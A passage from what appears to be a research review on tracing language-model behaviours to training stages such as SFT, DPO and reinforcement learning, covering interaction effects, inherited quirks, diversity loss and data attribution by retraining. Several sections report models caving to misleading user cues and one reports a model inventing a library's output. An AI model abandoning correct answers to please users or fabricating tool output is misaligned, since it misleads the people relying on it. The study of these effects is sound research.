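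Shi and colleagues also found a small set of features that were more active in the reinforcement learning model on questions that only this model, and not the base model, answered correctly. Switching these features off made the trained model worse at several kinds of task, and amplifying them in the base model made it better. This is the best evidence for reweighting in any of these studies, because it shows that strengthening features the base model already has can improve its performance. But it comes from reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, and DPO may work differently.

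Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Mechanistic Origins of Catastrophic Forgetting* by studying circuits, the groups of attention heads that carry out a task together. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned scientific questions faster with SFT than with a variant of GRPO, but SFT disrupted its original circuits more. However, the GRPO run started from the SFT model, so the two methods didn't begin with equally intact circuits. Neither this study nor Shi and colleagues' included DPO.

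Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning increased the intensity and diversity of activations inside language models, but that DPO did not follow this pattern.

### Narrow test models and ordinary post-training

Much of the evidence that SFT rewrites representations comes from models trained on a single narrow task, which may exaggerate the effect. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) took models from before and after narrow fine-tuning and compared their activations on random text unrelated to the task. The differences on the first few tokens were enough to identify the subject of the training data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed these traces.

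A likely reason is that narrow data never penalise a constant bias towards one topic. If every training example is about cooking, the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards cooking on every input. If the data also include other text, the same shift raises the loss on that text, so the model has to learn when cooking is relevant.

Researchers often test comparison tools on small models with a planted behaviour, because they know what the tool should find. But a tool that succeeds on such a model may only be detecting a constant shift that ordinary post-training, with its broad mixture of tasks, wouldn't produce. A better test would plant the same behaviour by adding a small share of examples to a general SFT mixture.

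The same concern applies to the comparisons of SFT and DPO. Chen and colleagues trained on 900 function-calling examples and acknowledge that their SFT signature may be this kind of trace. Wang and colleagues used even narrower data, since one of their SFT runs trained only on repetitive answers.

Chen and colleagues also applied their graph method to the Tülu 3 8B checkpoints, whose training is much closer to ordinary post-training. Each model's top features are the 32 with the strongest total connections. The overlap between two models is the number of features in both top-32 sets divided by the number in at least one.

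| Stage | Distance from the previous checkpoint | Overlap of top features |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| DPO | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| RLVR with PPO | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| RLVR with GRPO | 0.09 | 0.88 |

Here DPO moved the graph about 60% as far as SFT did and changed just as many of the top features. No reruns of these stages exist, so the share due to run-to-run variation is unknown. But the DPO distance of 0.20 is several times larger than any in the small DPO runs, and hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO leaves a model's internal structure mostly intact. Full DPO on about 271,000 pairs evidently changes a model much more than a few dozen steps on 398 pairs.

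The claim that SFT rewrites representations and DPO reweights them is best treated as a hypothesis. SFT moves representations further than DPO under common recipes, and in the one study with enough reruns, its effect clearly exceeded the noise. But SFT always had a much higher learning rate in these experiments, so the training objective may not be the cause of the gap. The evidence for the claim about DPO is weaker. In small runs, DPO's effect was close to the noise or barely changed the model's behaviour, while in larger or differently measured runs it changed features substantially. The toxicity studies fit reweighting better because DPO left the toxic neurons almost unchanged, but they had no SFT model for comparison.

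A direct test would match SFT and DPO in everything but the objective, using broad data, several seeds and at least two model families. It would compare the models at points where their behaviour has changed equally, applying the original model's probes and features to each. If the old probes still work after DPO and the same features are just more or less active, that would support the view that DPO reweights existing features. If the old probes fail after SFT but newly fitted ones succeed, that would support the view that SFT rewrites the representations. If both methods give the same result once the behavioural change is equal, the apparent difference between them came from how much each had changed the behaviour.

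## Assigning a behaviour to a training stage

The usual way to find out which stage produced a behaviour is to measure it in every checkpoint and credit each stage with the change since the previous checkpoint. If a model gives sycophantic answers to 10% of prompts before SFT and 30% afterwards, SFT is credited with the 20-point increase. This shows when the behaviour changed in one pipeline, but not what the same stage would have done from a different starting point, which a developer needs to know before dropping or replacing that stage.

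### Stage effects and combinations of stages

Suppose, as an invented example, that developers train three models from one base and measure the same behaviour in all four:

| | Without DPO | With DPO | Effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without SFT** | 10% | 12% | +2 |
| **With SFT** | 30% | 55% | +25 |
| **Effect of SFT** | +20 | +43 | |

A released pipeline usually includes only the base model, the SFT model and the model that went through both stages. Judging by those three, DPO is responsible for 25 points. But the model that went straight from the base to DPO shows that DPO adds only 2 points without SFT. The other 23 points appear only when a model goes through both stages, so they belong to the combination (statisticians call this an interaction):

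combination = (55 − 30) − (12 − 10) = 23

The final rate is therefore made up of 10 points from the base model, 20 from SFT alone, 2 from DPO alone and 23 from the combination of SFT and DPO. The usual method counts all 23 of those combination points as DPO's effect because DPO came last.

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a stage's effect as the final model's behaviour minus that of the model developers would have got by skipping the stage and running all the later ones. For DPO, the last stage here, this again gives 25 points. For SFT it gives 55 − 12 = 43, compared with 20 under the usual method. The two effects add up to 68 points, although the pipeline raised the rate by only 45, because each includes the 23 shared points. Both SFT figures are correct. The final rate would be 43 points lower without SFT, and the rate had risen by 20 points when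 SFT ended. Splitting the shared points evenly between the stages would make the effects add up to 45, but that split is only a convention.

The size of the combination also depends on the scale. Rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the same underlying effect moves a rate of 30% by more points than a rate of 10%. Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), correct for this. In the example, DPO adds 1.05 to the SFT model's log-odds and 0.20 to the base model's, so the combination remains. If DPO had raised the base model to 24%, it would have added about 1.05 in both cases, and an 11-point combination in percentages would have come only from the scale.

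The 23-point figure also includes noise from all four measurements. With 500 prompts per model, the choice of prompts alone gives it a standard error of about 3.6 points if the samples are independent. Variation between reruns adds to that error.

The missing fourth model would be trained with DPO directly on the base, which isn't quite the same treatment as DPO after SFT. Its reference model is the base instead of the SFT model. If the SFT model wrote some of the answers in the preference pairs, as in Tülu 3, those answers are also less typical of what the base would write. A low rate in the fourth model could come from either difference.

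### Stages that depend on each other or replace each other

In real pipelines, combining training stages can have both positive and negative effects. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) trained models to use software tools over several turns of conversation. Without SFT first, its version of DPO made an 8-billion-weight model much worse on every measure except slot-filling, which is asking the user for details that a tool needs. After SFT, the same method improved slot-filling by 17% compared with SFT alone, but the score for recognising requests that no tool can handle fell by 10%. A smaller, 3.1-billion-weight model improved on every measure when DPO followed SFT and did poorly with DPO alone.

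In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, accuracy on paraphrase detection was 89.87% after SFT alone, 89.46% after DPO alone and 90.05% after both. How much the stages interact also depends on the base model's score. If that were 63%, for example, DPO would add about 26 points on its own but only 0.18 after SFT, an interaction of about −26 points. The usual method of measuring the gain after each stage in turn would credit SFT with almost all of the improvement, although DPO alone could have produced nearly as much. The paper's explanation is that its preference pairs carried much the same information as its SFT labels.

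The settings of one stage can also change the apparent effect of the next. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) lowered the SFT learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama 3 8B and to 1 × 10⁻⁶ for Mistral 7B, then ran preference training with unchanged settings. The lower rate improved the SFT models moderately, and after simple preference optimisation the gain was about 5 points for Llama and 6 for Mistral. Someone comparing only the checkpoints before and after preference training would have credited the extra gain to that stage rather than to the lower SFT learning rate.

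A team can also test whether a shorter pipeline is enough to produce a behaviour. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind researchers applied Gemini's SFT mixture to a model that had only been pretrained. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. This is evidence that those properties don't need the later stages, but it doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning could produce them if SFT hadn't already done so. The researchers also warn against extending the result to other model families.

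### Why the size of an update doesn't measure responsibility

The effect of a change depends on what the model could already do, so a behaviour can't be assigned to a stage just by finding which one changed the weights or representations most. In another invented example, SFT raises the log-odds of a behaviour from −7 to −3, which increases its rate from 0.1% to 4.7%. DPO then raises the log-odds from −3 to 0, a smaller change, but the rate increases from 4.7% to 50%. The same DPO change applied to the base model would have raised the rate only to 1.8%, so most of DPO's effect on the rate depended on the earlier SFT.

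The function-calling experiment in the previous section showed a similar mismatch. GRPO improved accuracy far more than SFT did, but only SFT detectably changed the feature graph.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) show that adding a single direction to a base model's activations can make it cave to a misleading cue in a multiple-choice question, such as "I think the answer is B" when B is wrong. A model "caves" if it answers correctly without the cue but switches to the cued option with it. They computed the difference in layer 12 activations between the SFT and base versions of Tülu 3 8B, then added it to the base model at the point where it answers. The base model then chose the cued wrong option on 87% of 120 test items, compared with 78% for the SFT model. Adding a random direction had no such effect.

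Without the cue, the shifted model answered only 40% of the items correctly, compared with 79% for the SFT model, so it wasn't a copy of the SFT model. Some of its cued answers may therefore reflect generally lower accuracy. But the experiment shows that the behaviour doesn't depend on most of what SFT changed, so the total size of the SFT update is a poor guide to the behaviour.

The size of an update still helps in interpreting a null result. In the same study, reinforcement learning left the effect of cues unchanged in Tülu 3 70B (a difference of −0.001), but that update was 45 times smaller than the one in the 8B model. The result is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning on a 70B model can't affect cue-following.

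### Introduced, amplified or inherited

"Which stage did it?" can have three kinds of answer, depending mainly on what the base model does.

| Answer | What the base model does | What the stage did |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | Doesn't show the behaviour in any format it can handle | Taught the behaviour |
| Amplified | Shows it in the same situations, but less often or less strongly | Made it more frequent or stronger |
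| Inherited and exposed | Shows it in another format, or after a few examples in the prompt | Made it appear in the format that users see |

More than one of these answers can apply to a behaviour, because one stage may introduce it and another amplify it. It is also hard to show that a base model never does something. If 500 prompts produce no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, so a stage that raises a behaviour from 0.5% to 20% is hard to distinguish from one that introduces it.

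### Quirks that came from SFT data

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest cases of introduced behaviour. Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach one thing, and the model also learns accidental patterns in the mixture. In Tülu 3's SFT data, for example, 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" are in a single coding dataset, and the trained model sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested code. Only 220 of about 940,000 prompts teach Tülu 3 who made it, but they were enough to make it sometimes claim that its developer also made other companies' models.

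Murray and colleagues followed three such quirks through the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B:

- short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian
- code without any introduction when the prompt contains "Write a Python function"
- a particular style of mathematical solution when the problem has an elaborate framing

They measured each quirk as the rate of the behaviour with the trigger minus the rate without it. For the first quirk, they asked the same questions in English and in Malay and compared how often the answers were short. The subtraction matters because a later stage might shorten all answers, which would raise the Malay rate without strengthening the link between Malay and short answers.

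DPO and RLVR strengthened the quirks in some cases and weakened them in others, in ways the researchers couldn't predict, but didn't remove them. One quirk remained even though it led to wrong answers on mathematics problems, where RLVR had rewarded correct ones. Many SFT examples with LaTeX (a notation for typesetting mathematics) use a Python library called sympy, which Tülu 3 can't run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems, the final model used sympy 50% more often and solved fewer problems, because it made up the library's output.

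The persistence of these quirks can't show how often later stages remove one, because Murray and colleagues started from behaviours of the finished model and then looked for their origins in the SFT data. This method excludes any quirk that DPO or RLVR had removed. For a fair estimate, researchers would need to identify quirks in the SFT checkpoint and count how many survive. Murray and colleagues also didn't search the DPO data, which could have reinforced some of the quirks.

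Tülu 3's tendency to end solutions with "I hope it is correct" is the quirk with the strongest evidence for being "introduced". More than 100,000 SFT examples contain this pattern, and models that Murray and colleagues trained without the phrase never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. For most of the other quirks, the evidence is that the trigger and the behaviour occur together in the SFT data.

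### A bias that the base model already had

Gupta and colleagues found the mechanism that makes a model give up a correct answer to follow a cue in models that had only been through pretraining. The behaviour therefore need not come from post-training, even though human raters can prefer answers that agree with them. The study tested four kinds of cue, including a user's suggestion and an invented earlier answer by the model. To find the attention heads responsible (the parallel units that make up each attention layer), the researchers replaced a head's output on the cued prompt with its output on the same prompt without the cue, and checked whether the correct answer returned. In three of five models, replacing the outputs of the eight most effective heads restored 69–92% of the answers that had switched, across all four kinds of cue, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight.

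Most of the base models that Gupta and colleagues tested already caved to cues in plain text, which suggests that the behaviour predates post-training. They also copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the aligned model, and caving barely changed. This result is less direct evidence. It shows only that post-training's changes to those weights don't explain the caving, since the heads still receive inputs from other layers that post-training changed.

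SFT made the mechanism active in the chat format. Training the Llama 3.1 8B base model with LoRA on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, raised caving in chat format to at least the level of the full Tülu 3 SFT model. Blocking the cue's influence on the eight heads undid 54–73% of these models' switched answers, so the new behaviour relied largely on the old mechanism. Without any training, placing eight ordinary chat turns before the question raised the base model's caving from 22% to 69% on a set of items where an aligned model caved. The same text did not have this effect when it wasn't written as a conversation.

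The usual calculation would attribute caving in chat format to SFT, and SFT did make the difference. But the model didn't need sycophantic examples to start caving, so removing them from the SFT data might not help, because almost any assistant training could expose the bias.

The final reinforcement learning stage then amplified the models' tendency to follow cues towards wrong answers. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong answer it pointed to, before and after this stage, in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The effect grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of these increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. To test whether attention was responsible, they ran each 7B or 8B checkpoint with the other checkpoint's attention patterns in six middle layers. When the cue was a suggested answer, this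 moved its effect 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level.

Some of the first random sets of control layers in Tülu also moved the effect by 63–74%, because they included a layer with one of the important heads. A second set of controls, which avoided the layers already implicated, moved it by less than 30%. So the swap is good evidence that changed attention accounts for much of the amplification, but not that this happens only in those six layers. All these models had been trained with DPO before reinforcement learning, so the study can't show whether reinforcement learning would amplify the bias without DPO.

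Amplification can also extend over several stages. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, counted a Mandarin construction meaning "not X, but Y", which language models tend to overuse, in 12 checkpoints from five model families. It became more frequent in all five steps from base to SFT and in both available steps from SFT to DPO. In the DPO data, preferred answers were 14.7% more likely than rejected ones to contain it for Tülu 3 and 26.5% more likely for OLMo 2. This is consistent with the models learning the habit from the DPO pairs, but Peng and colleagues note that these observational comparisons don't establish which stage or data caused the rise. They propose repeating the DPO stage from the same SFT model after editing only the pairs that contain the construction.

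### Where Olmo 3 loses diversity

Karouzos and colleagues asked which training stage makes a model's answers more alike. They compared 13 Olmo 3 7B checkpoints on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers, converted each to a vector that represents its meaning, and averaged the distances between the vectors. By this measure, the Think line lost 62% of the base model's diversity at SFT, lost another 4% at DPO and regained 4% at reinforcement learning. They report that the Instruct line lost 38%, 23% and 5% at the same three stages.

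These figures suggest that SFT did most of the damage in both lines, but the Instruct SFT run started from the Think SFT model, not from the base. Measuring each change from the checkpoint where training actually started gives a different result:

| Checkpoint | Started from | Diversity (% of base) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think SFT | Base | 38 | −62 |
| Think DPO | Think SFT | 34 | −4 |
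| Think final | Think DPO | 38 | +4 |
| Instruct SFT | Think SFT | 62 | +24 |
| Instruct DPO | Instruct SFT | 39 | −23 |
| Instruct final | Instruct DPO | 34 | −5 |

The Instruct SFT run therefore increased diversity. Its reported 38% loss combines the Think run's 62-point loss with a 24-point recovery. So the same objective, SFT, had opposite effects in two runs on about the same number of examples. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, since two related teacher models wrote the Think answers, while the Instruct answers came from a wider range of sources. That is plausible, but retraining a model that has already lost diversity may also restore some of it. Training the base model directly on the Instruct data would help separate the two explanations.

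The paper says DPO removed little from the Think model because little was left. But DPO removed 37% from the Instruct SFT model, and the same share would have been 14 points for Think, which lost only 4. Differences in training could also explain the gap, since the learning rate was more than twelve times as high for Instruct DPO as for Think DPO, and the two runs used different preference pairs. How much the effect depended on the starting model therefore can't be determined from the DPO figures.

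Six RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO, kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. They scored 50–61% on school mathematics, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. Because some of them had hardly improved, their diversity doesn't show that reinforcement learning improves a model without narrowing its answers.

The answer also depends on what "diversity" means. The final Think model's stories were much more varied in wording than the base model's, but more alike in meaning. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but less than 10% remained on one of the programming tests, where post-training had mostly removed programs that didn't work.

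In terms of the three answers, Think SFT introduced the loss of diversity, and the Instruct line inherited it. Instruct SFT partly reversed the loss, but Instruct DPO brought most of the loss back.

### Errors in comparing successive checkpoints

Without the base model, a comparison can't distinguish what SFT added from what was already there. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play cooperation games against each other for 200 rounds, and compared models that could see the last 2 rounds with models that could see the last 40. The longer history reduced cooperation by an average of about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 in SFT models and 11 in models that had also been through preference or reward training. About 7 of the 10 points added to the base models' drop were therefore present after SFT. They calculated the differences within each of seven model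 lines before averaging them, which keeps differences between families from being mistaken for stage effects. However, one of the lines is Olmo 3 Instruct, whose "SFT" difference also includes the Think SFT run.

A prompt format that only the later checkpoints can handle can make post-training seem to cause a behaviour. Gupta and colleagues measured caving, or abandoning a correct answer, in six models before and after post-training. Four of the six base models hardly ever answered correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In that format, post-training appeared to increase caving in four models. In plain text, which both versions can handle, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. Post-training significantly reduced plain-text caving in four of the six models and increased it only in OLMo 2, from 33% to 43%. Even that increase wasn't significant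 when the researchers scored the generated text instead of the probabilities of the answer letters.

The best precaution is to test every checkpoint in at least two formats and report its accuracy in each. A comparison of how often two models cave to a cue should also use only questions that both answer correctly without it. Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the reasoning format was suppressing diversity by making the Think models answer without reasoning first. This didn't restore the lost diversity, so the format had not been suppressing it.

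Measuring a model only at the end of each stage can't show whether a behaviour changed early, late or in both directions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved checkpoints throughout SFT and DPO and tracked whether models supported, opposed or stayed neutral on contested topics. When they trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. It came close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Someone with only the final checkpoint couldn't have known that halving such a run would barely affect the behaviour. A behaviour might also rise and fall within a stage, in which case the measured effect would depend on when the developer stopped training.

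A behaviour can be wrongly attributed to the training objective when the data caused it. Bhatia and colleagues used SFT to train the same Llama model on either WildChat or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions. Neutral answers rose by 38 points with WildChat but only 1 point with Alpaca, which raised supportive answers by 15 points. Most of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral, while most of those in Alpaca were supportive.

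DPO hardly changed the models' positions when it used two standard preference datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar positions. Bhatia and colleagues then made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO on these pairs raised the probability of a supportive answer on immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were preferred. When they reversed the labels, the model moved only partway towards opposition, which the SFT model had rarely expressed. The effect of DPO therefore depended on both its data and the SFT model it started from.

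In reinforcement learning, the reward can cause a specific behaviour, just as training data can. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that its models began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. Withdrawing the personality didn't prevent the habit in GPT-5.5, which mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Blaming reinforcement learning in general would not have identified anything specific to fix. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data.

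## Confirming the cause by retraining and by tracing training data

Comparing checkpoints can suggest which stage produced a behaviour, but confirming the cause takes an experiment. The investigator changes the suspected ingredient, retrains from the same starting checkpoint and measures the behaviour again. Interpreting the result requires two control runs. A rerun on the original data shows whether the behaviour comes back, and a rerun with an equally large random change shows how much any change of that size would affect the behaviour.

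### Tracing bold formatting to preference pairs

OLMo 2 7B uses far more bold formatting after DPO than before it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, sampled answers to 500 user prompts from each checkpoint and found about 6.1 bold markers per answer in the DPO model and 1.1 in the SFT model. The DPO data contains 378,341 preference pairs. Their method for finding the pairs responsible for a behaviour represents both the change in behaviour and each pair as a direction in the SFT model's activations:

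1. Give the same prompt to the SFT and DPO models and keep both answers.
2. Run both answers through the SFT model and average the residual-stream activations over each answer's tokens. Subtract the SFT answer's average from the DPO answer's to get the behaviour vector.
3. Do the same for every preference pair, subtracting the rejected answer's average from the preferred answer's.
4. Rank the pairs by the cosine between their vectors and the behaviour vector.
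5. Remove the top-ranked pairs, or swap their preferred and rejected answers, and repeat DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

Because the SFT model computes all the activations, the vectors reflect differences between texts, not between two sets of weights.

Suppose the first number in a vector measures bold formatting and the second measures length. If the DPO model's answers use more bold formatting and are a little longer, the behaviour vector might be (3, 1).

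| Preferred answer, compared with the rejected one | Vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Bolder and longer | (2, 1) | 0.99 |
| Longer, equally bold | (0, 2) | 0.32 |
| Less bold, longer | (−2, 1) | −0.71 |

The pair in the second row gets a positive score although its answers don't differ in bold formatting. The behaviour vector contains everything that differs between the two models' answers, so a ranking for bold formatting will also pick up some pairs that teach length. Building the vector from answers of similar length would reduce this problem. An investigator could also check the ranking by counting the bold markers in each pair.

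Xiao and Aranguri found a change in bold formatting without looking for it. They computed the cosines between random user prompts and random preference pairs, then grouped prompts and pairs with similar scores. In one group, the DPO model had started to put section titles in bold. For example, its answer about academic dishonesty matched a training pair on an unrelated topic, hunger and fullness, whose preferred answer also had bold headings.

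This makes the pairs a plausible cause of the bold formatting, but Xiao and Aranguri never retrained the model to test this. Each test requires a full DPO run, so they tested only one behaviour, a safety-related one in which the DPO model complied with some requests that the SFT model refused.

### What the retraining found

For that test, they averaged the behaviour vectors of 150 prompts at layer 20. They compared the resulting ranking with two others, one based on the similarity between each pair's DPO gradient and the gradients for examples of the behaviour, and one based on a language model's judgement of how harmful each answer was. The table shows the percentage of unwanted responses after retraining, which was 7.6% with unchanged data.

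| Pairs chosen by | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Behaviour vector | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Gradient similarity | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Language-model judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the behaviour vector ranked highest reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their answers reduced it by 78%. But swapping 30,000 random pairs also reduced it by 35%, probably because reversed labels weaken everything the model learns from DPO. Compared with the random controls, removal still reduced the behaviour by 57% and swapping by 67%, which is good evidence that the selected pairs helped cause it.

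The table is weaker evidence that the behaviour vector gives the best ranking. The three random removals differ by up to 1.5 points, which is more than the gap between the vector and the judge at 30,000 pairs. The published confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. At 3,000 pairs, both other rankings did better than the vector.

Removing pairs didn't reduce scores on school mathematics, but swapping the labels in 30,000 pairs lowered the scores from 72.5% to about 68–69%. This happened with every ranking used to choose the pairs, including the random one, so the loss came from how many labels were reversed and not from which pairs were chosen.

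Twenty language models wrote the answers in the preference data, so Xiao and Aranguri also removed every pair with an answer from the four models most overrepresented among the top-ranked pairs. This lowered the rate of the behaviour to 2.3%, and to 1.2% with a variant of the ranking. Some of the reduction may come from removing so much data. The first test removed at least 99,000 pairs, over a quarter of the data, and they ran no control that removed four models at random. The gradient and judge rankings picked different sets of four models, and removing those also cut the rate by more than half.

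Ranking all the pairs with the behaviour vector took about 12 hours on an H100 GPU and cost $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the vector. Goodfire, the interpretability company that ran the study, reports in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* that it drew the 150 prompts from a pool of 8,000. It sampled 400 answers to each prompt in the pool, so a language model had to score 3.2 million answers. A vector for bold formatting would be much cheaper to build, because a short script can count the markers. Retraining was probably the largest cost, since covering every combination of four rankings, three sizes and two kinds of change took 24 DPO runs.

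### When removing the suspected data changes nothing

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee retrained a model to test the cause of bold formatting, using SFT rather than DPO. They trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on about 25,000 of Olmo 3's Think SFT examples, starting from the pre-SFT checkpoint. They then deleted every bold marker from the training data and trained again, but the share of answers that used bold formatting didn't fall.

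They also ranked the examples by their likely influence on seven behaviours and removed the top 10% or 25%. For most behaviours, including bold formatting, this worked no better than removing random examples. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples included a statement that the user's feelings were valid, but removing the 10% ranked highest for this behaviour didn't make the model do it less.

The ranking methods can work when a distinct set of examples causes the behaviour. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples known to cause a harmful behaviour with 6,000 ordinary ones, and a model trained on the mixture showed the behaviour in 18.7% of answers. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language-model judge ranked highest reduced this to 0%, while removing 6,000 at random reduced it only to 13.9%.

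They explain the other results by suggesting that the starting checkpoint already had many of these behaviours as part of an assistant persona, which SFT of almost any kind brings out. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of these behaviours, though bold formatting was less common. This resembles the inherited behaviours in the previous section.

Refusal was an exception. Removing the top-ranked examples from the full mixture reduced it, and adding such examples to the coding-only data brought it back. Together, these results are stronger evidence than either alone, because the examples mattered in one dataset and were enough to produce refusal in another.

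Removing the examples ranked highest for mentions of ethical frameworks reduced those mentions, but the retrained model also scored like the untrained checkpoint on every other behaviour, so the training itself had failed. The loss of one behaviour is evidence about its cause only if the retrained model learns the rest of the stage normally.

These results don't establish what caused the bold formatting in OLMo 2. The adapter was a small replica of SFT that gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released model. Rosser and Lee also measured how many answers contained any bold text, not how many bold markers each contained. A direct test for OLMo 2 would delete the markers from both answers in every preference pair and repeat DPO. If the number of markers stayed near 1.1 per answer, differences in bold formatting within the pairs would be the likely cause. If it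 still rose to about 6, the model would probably be learning something broader from DPO, such as writing long answers with sections, that leads it to add bold headings.

### Carrying a treated model and a control through later stages

A change to one stage's data can lose its effect in later stages, so both the changed model and its control should go through the rest of the pipeline. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* shows how to do this for the last part of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, when the model sees 50 billion tokens. The study paired 7,814 documents with others of similar type, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data.

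The inserted documents replaced about 0.2% of the original text segments in the treated model's training data. The control was the Allen Institute's released model, trained with the same seed on otherwise the same data in the same order. Both models then went through identical SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR. The researchers ran these stages on the control themselves instead of using the institute's finished Instruct model, so that differences in software or settings wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the documents. After these stages, 89% of the average effect of including a document remained.

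The coin flips matter because a change to the data can also affect related material. Scientific papers that neither model was trained on became more likely under the treated model because it was trained on other papers. Comparing the two models only on the inserted documents would have counted this general effect as the effect of each document. Subtracting the change for the other document in each pair removes this general effect, on average. A third run with a different seed showed how much two models trained on the same data normally differ.

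The same design would work for bold formatting in SFT. The investigator would divide the prompts into pairs of similar topics, choose one topic from each pair by coin flip, and delete the bold markers from its answers. The treated and control models would then go through SFT with the same seed, followed by the same DPO stage. A larger fall in bold text on the chosen topics than on the others would show that the model learns formatting topic by topic. An equal fall on both sets of topics would suggest a change in its general style, although a rerun with another seed would be needed to rule out chance. Measuring both models before and after DPO would show whether DPO restores the bold formatting.

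If the SFT model normally writes some of the DPO answers, the investigator also has to decide whether to regenerate them. Keeping the original pairs isolates the effect that passes through the SFT weights. Generating new pairs from each SFT model adds the effect through the preference data. This is closer to what would happen if a developer changed the recipe.

### Estimating a stage effect without retraining

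The stage effect in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* compares the final model with one that skipped the stage, which normally means training that second model. Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect from a record of the original run instead. They start with the weight change from each step of the stage and calculate how much of it would survive the later steps. In the simplest case, without momentum or weight decay, the rule is

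dₖ₊₁ ≈ (1 − ηₖHₖ) dₖ

Here dₖ is the difference at step k between the actual weights and the weights the model would have had if training had skipped the earlier step, and ηₖ is the learning rate. Hₖ is the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its gradient changes as the weights change. For a whole model, d is a vector and H is a matrix.

For example, suppose a step moved one weight by 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature is 2. Every later step multiplies the resulting difference by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so after ten steps it is about 0.054. If the log-probability of the behaviour rises by 3 for each unit of this weight, the step's estimated effect is 0.054 × 3, or about 0.16. The estimated effect of a training stage is the sum of the estimates for all its steps.

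This method relies on several approximations. It takes the curvature from the path that training actually took, although a model that skipped the stage would have taken a different one. It assumes that behaviour changes in proportion to the change in the weights, and that the effects of separate steps can be added together. The formulas also assume stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whereas SFT and DPO normally use a version of Adam.

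Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on the error:

error ≤ ½ L D² exp(2ηΛ(K − s))

D is the total length of the stage's steps, and K − s is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. The highest learning rate used is η, Λ measures how unstable training is, and L depends mainly on how quickly the curvature changes. Doubling the length of the steps quadruples the limit, and adding later training steps can raise it exponentially. If the curvature in the example were −2, each later step would multiply the difference by 1.2, so ten steps would turn 0.5 into 3.1, and small errors would grow in the same way.

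The method should therefore work best for a short, late stage with small updates, as in many DPO runs, and worst for an early stage with large updates. In the Olmo 3 Instruct recipe, the peak learning rate times the number of steps is at least 130 times larger for SFT than for DPO. If D differs by the same factor, the limit on the error is about 17,000 times higher for SFT, even before counting the later steps. The actual error could be far below the limit in both cases.

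Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates of the effects of three stages with the results of retraining the model without each stage. The correlations were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97 for a Gemma 3 model that classified toxic comments, and 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84 for a model that classified photographs of faces. A high correlation shows that the method identifies which test examples a stage affected most, but not that it estimates the size of the effect correctly. If every estimate were double the true value, the correlation would still be 1. None of the tests involved DPO or model-generated text.

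The estimate can also take longer than retraining. With a 410-million-weight Pythia model and 8,000 examples, ordinary LoRA training took 979 seconds. Recording the run raised this to 1,049 seconds, and the calculation afterwards took another 1,497. The method saves time only when an investigator tests many stages or behaviours and can reuse the slow part. It also helps little with most released models, because their developers don't publish the gradients and optimiser values from every step.

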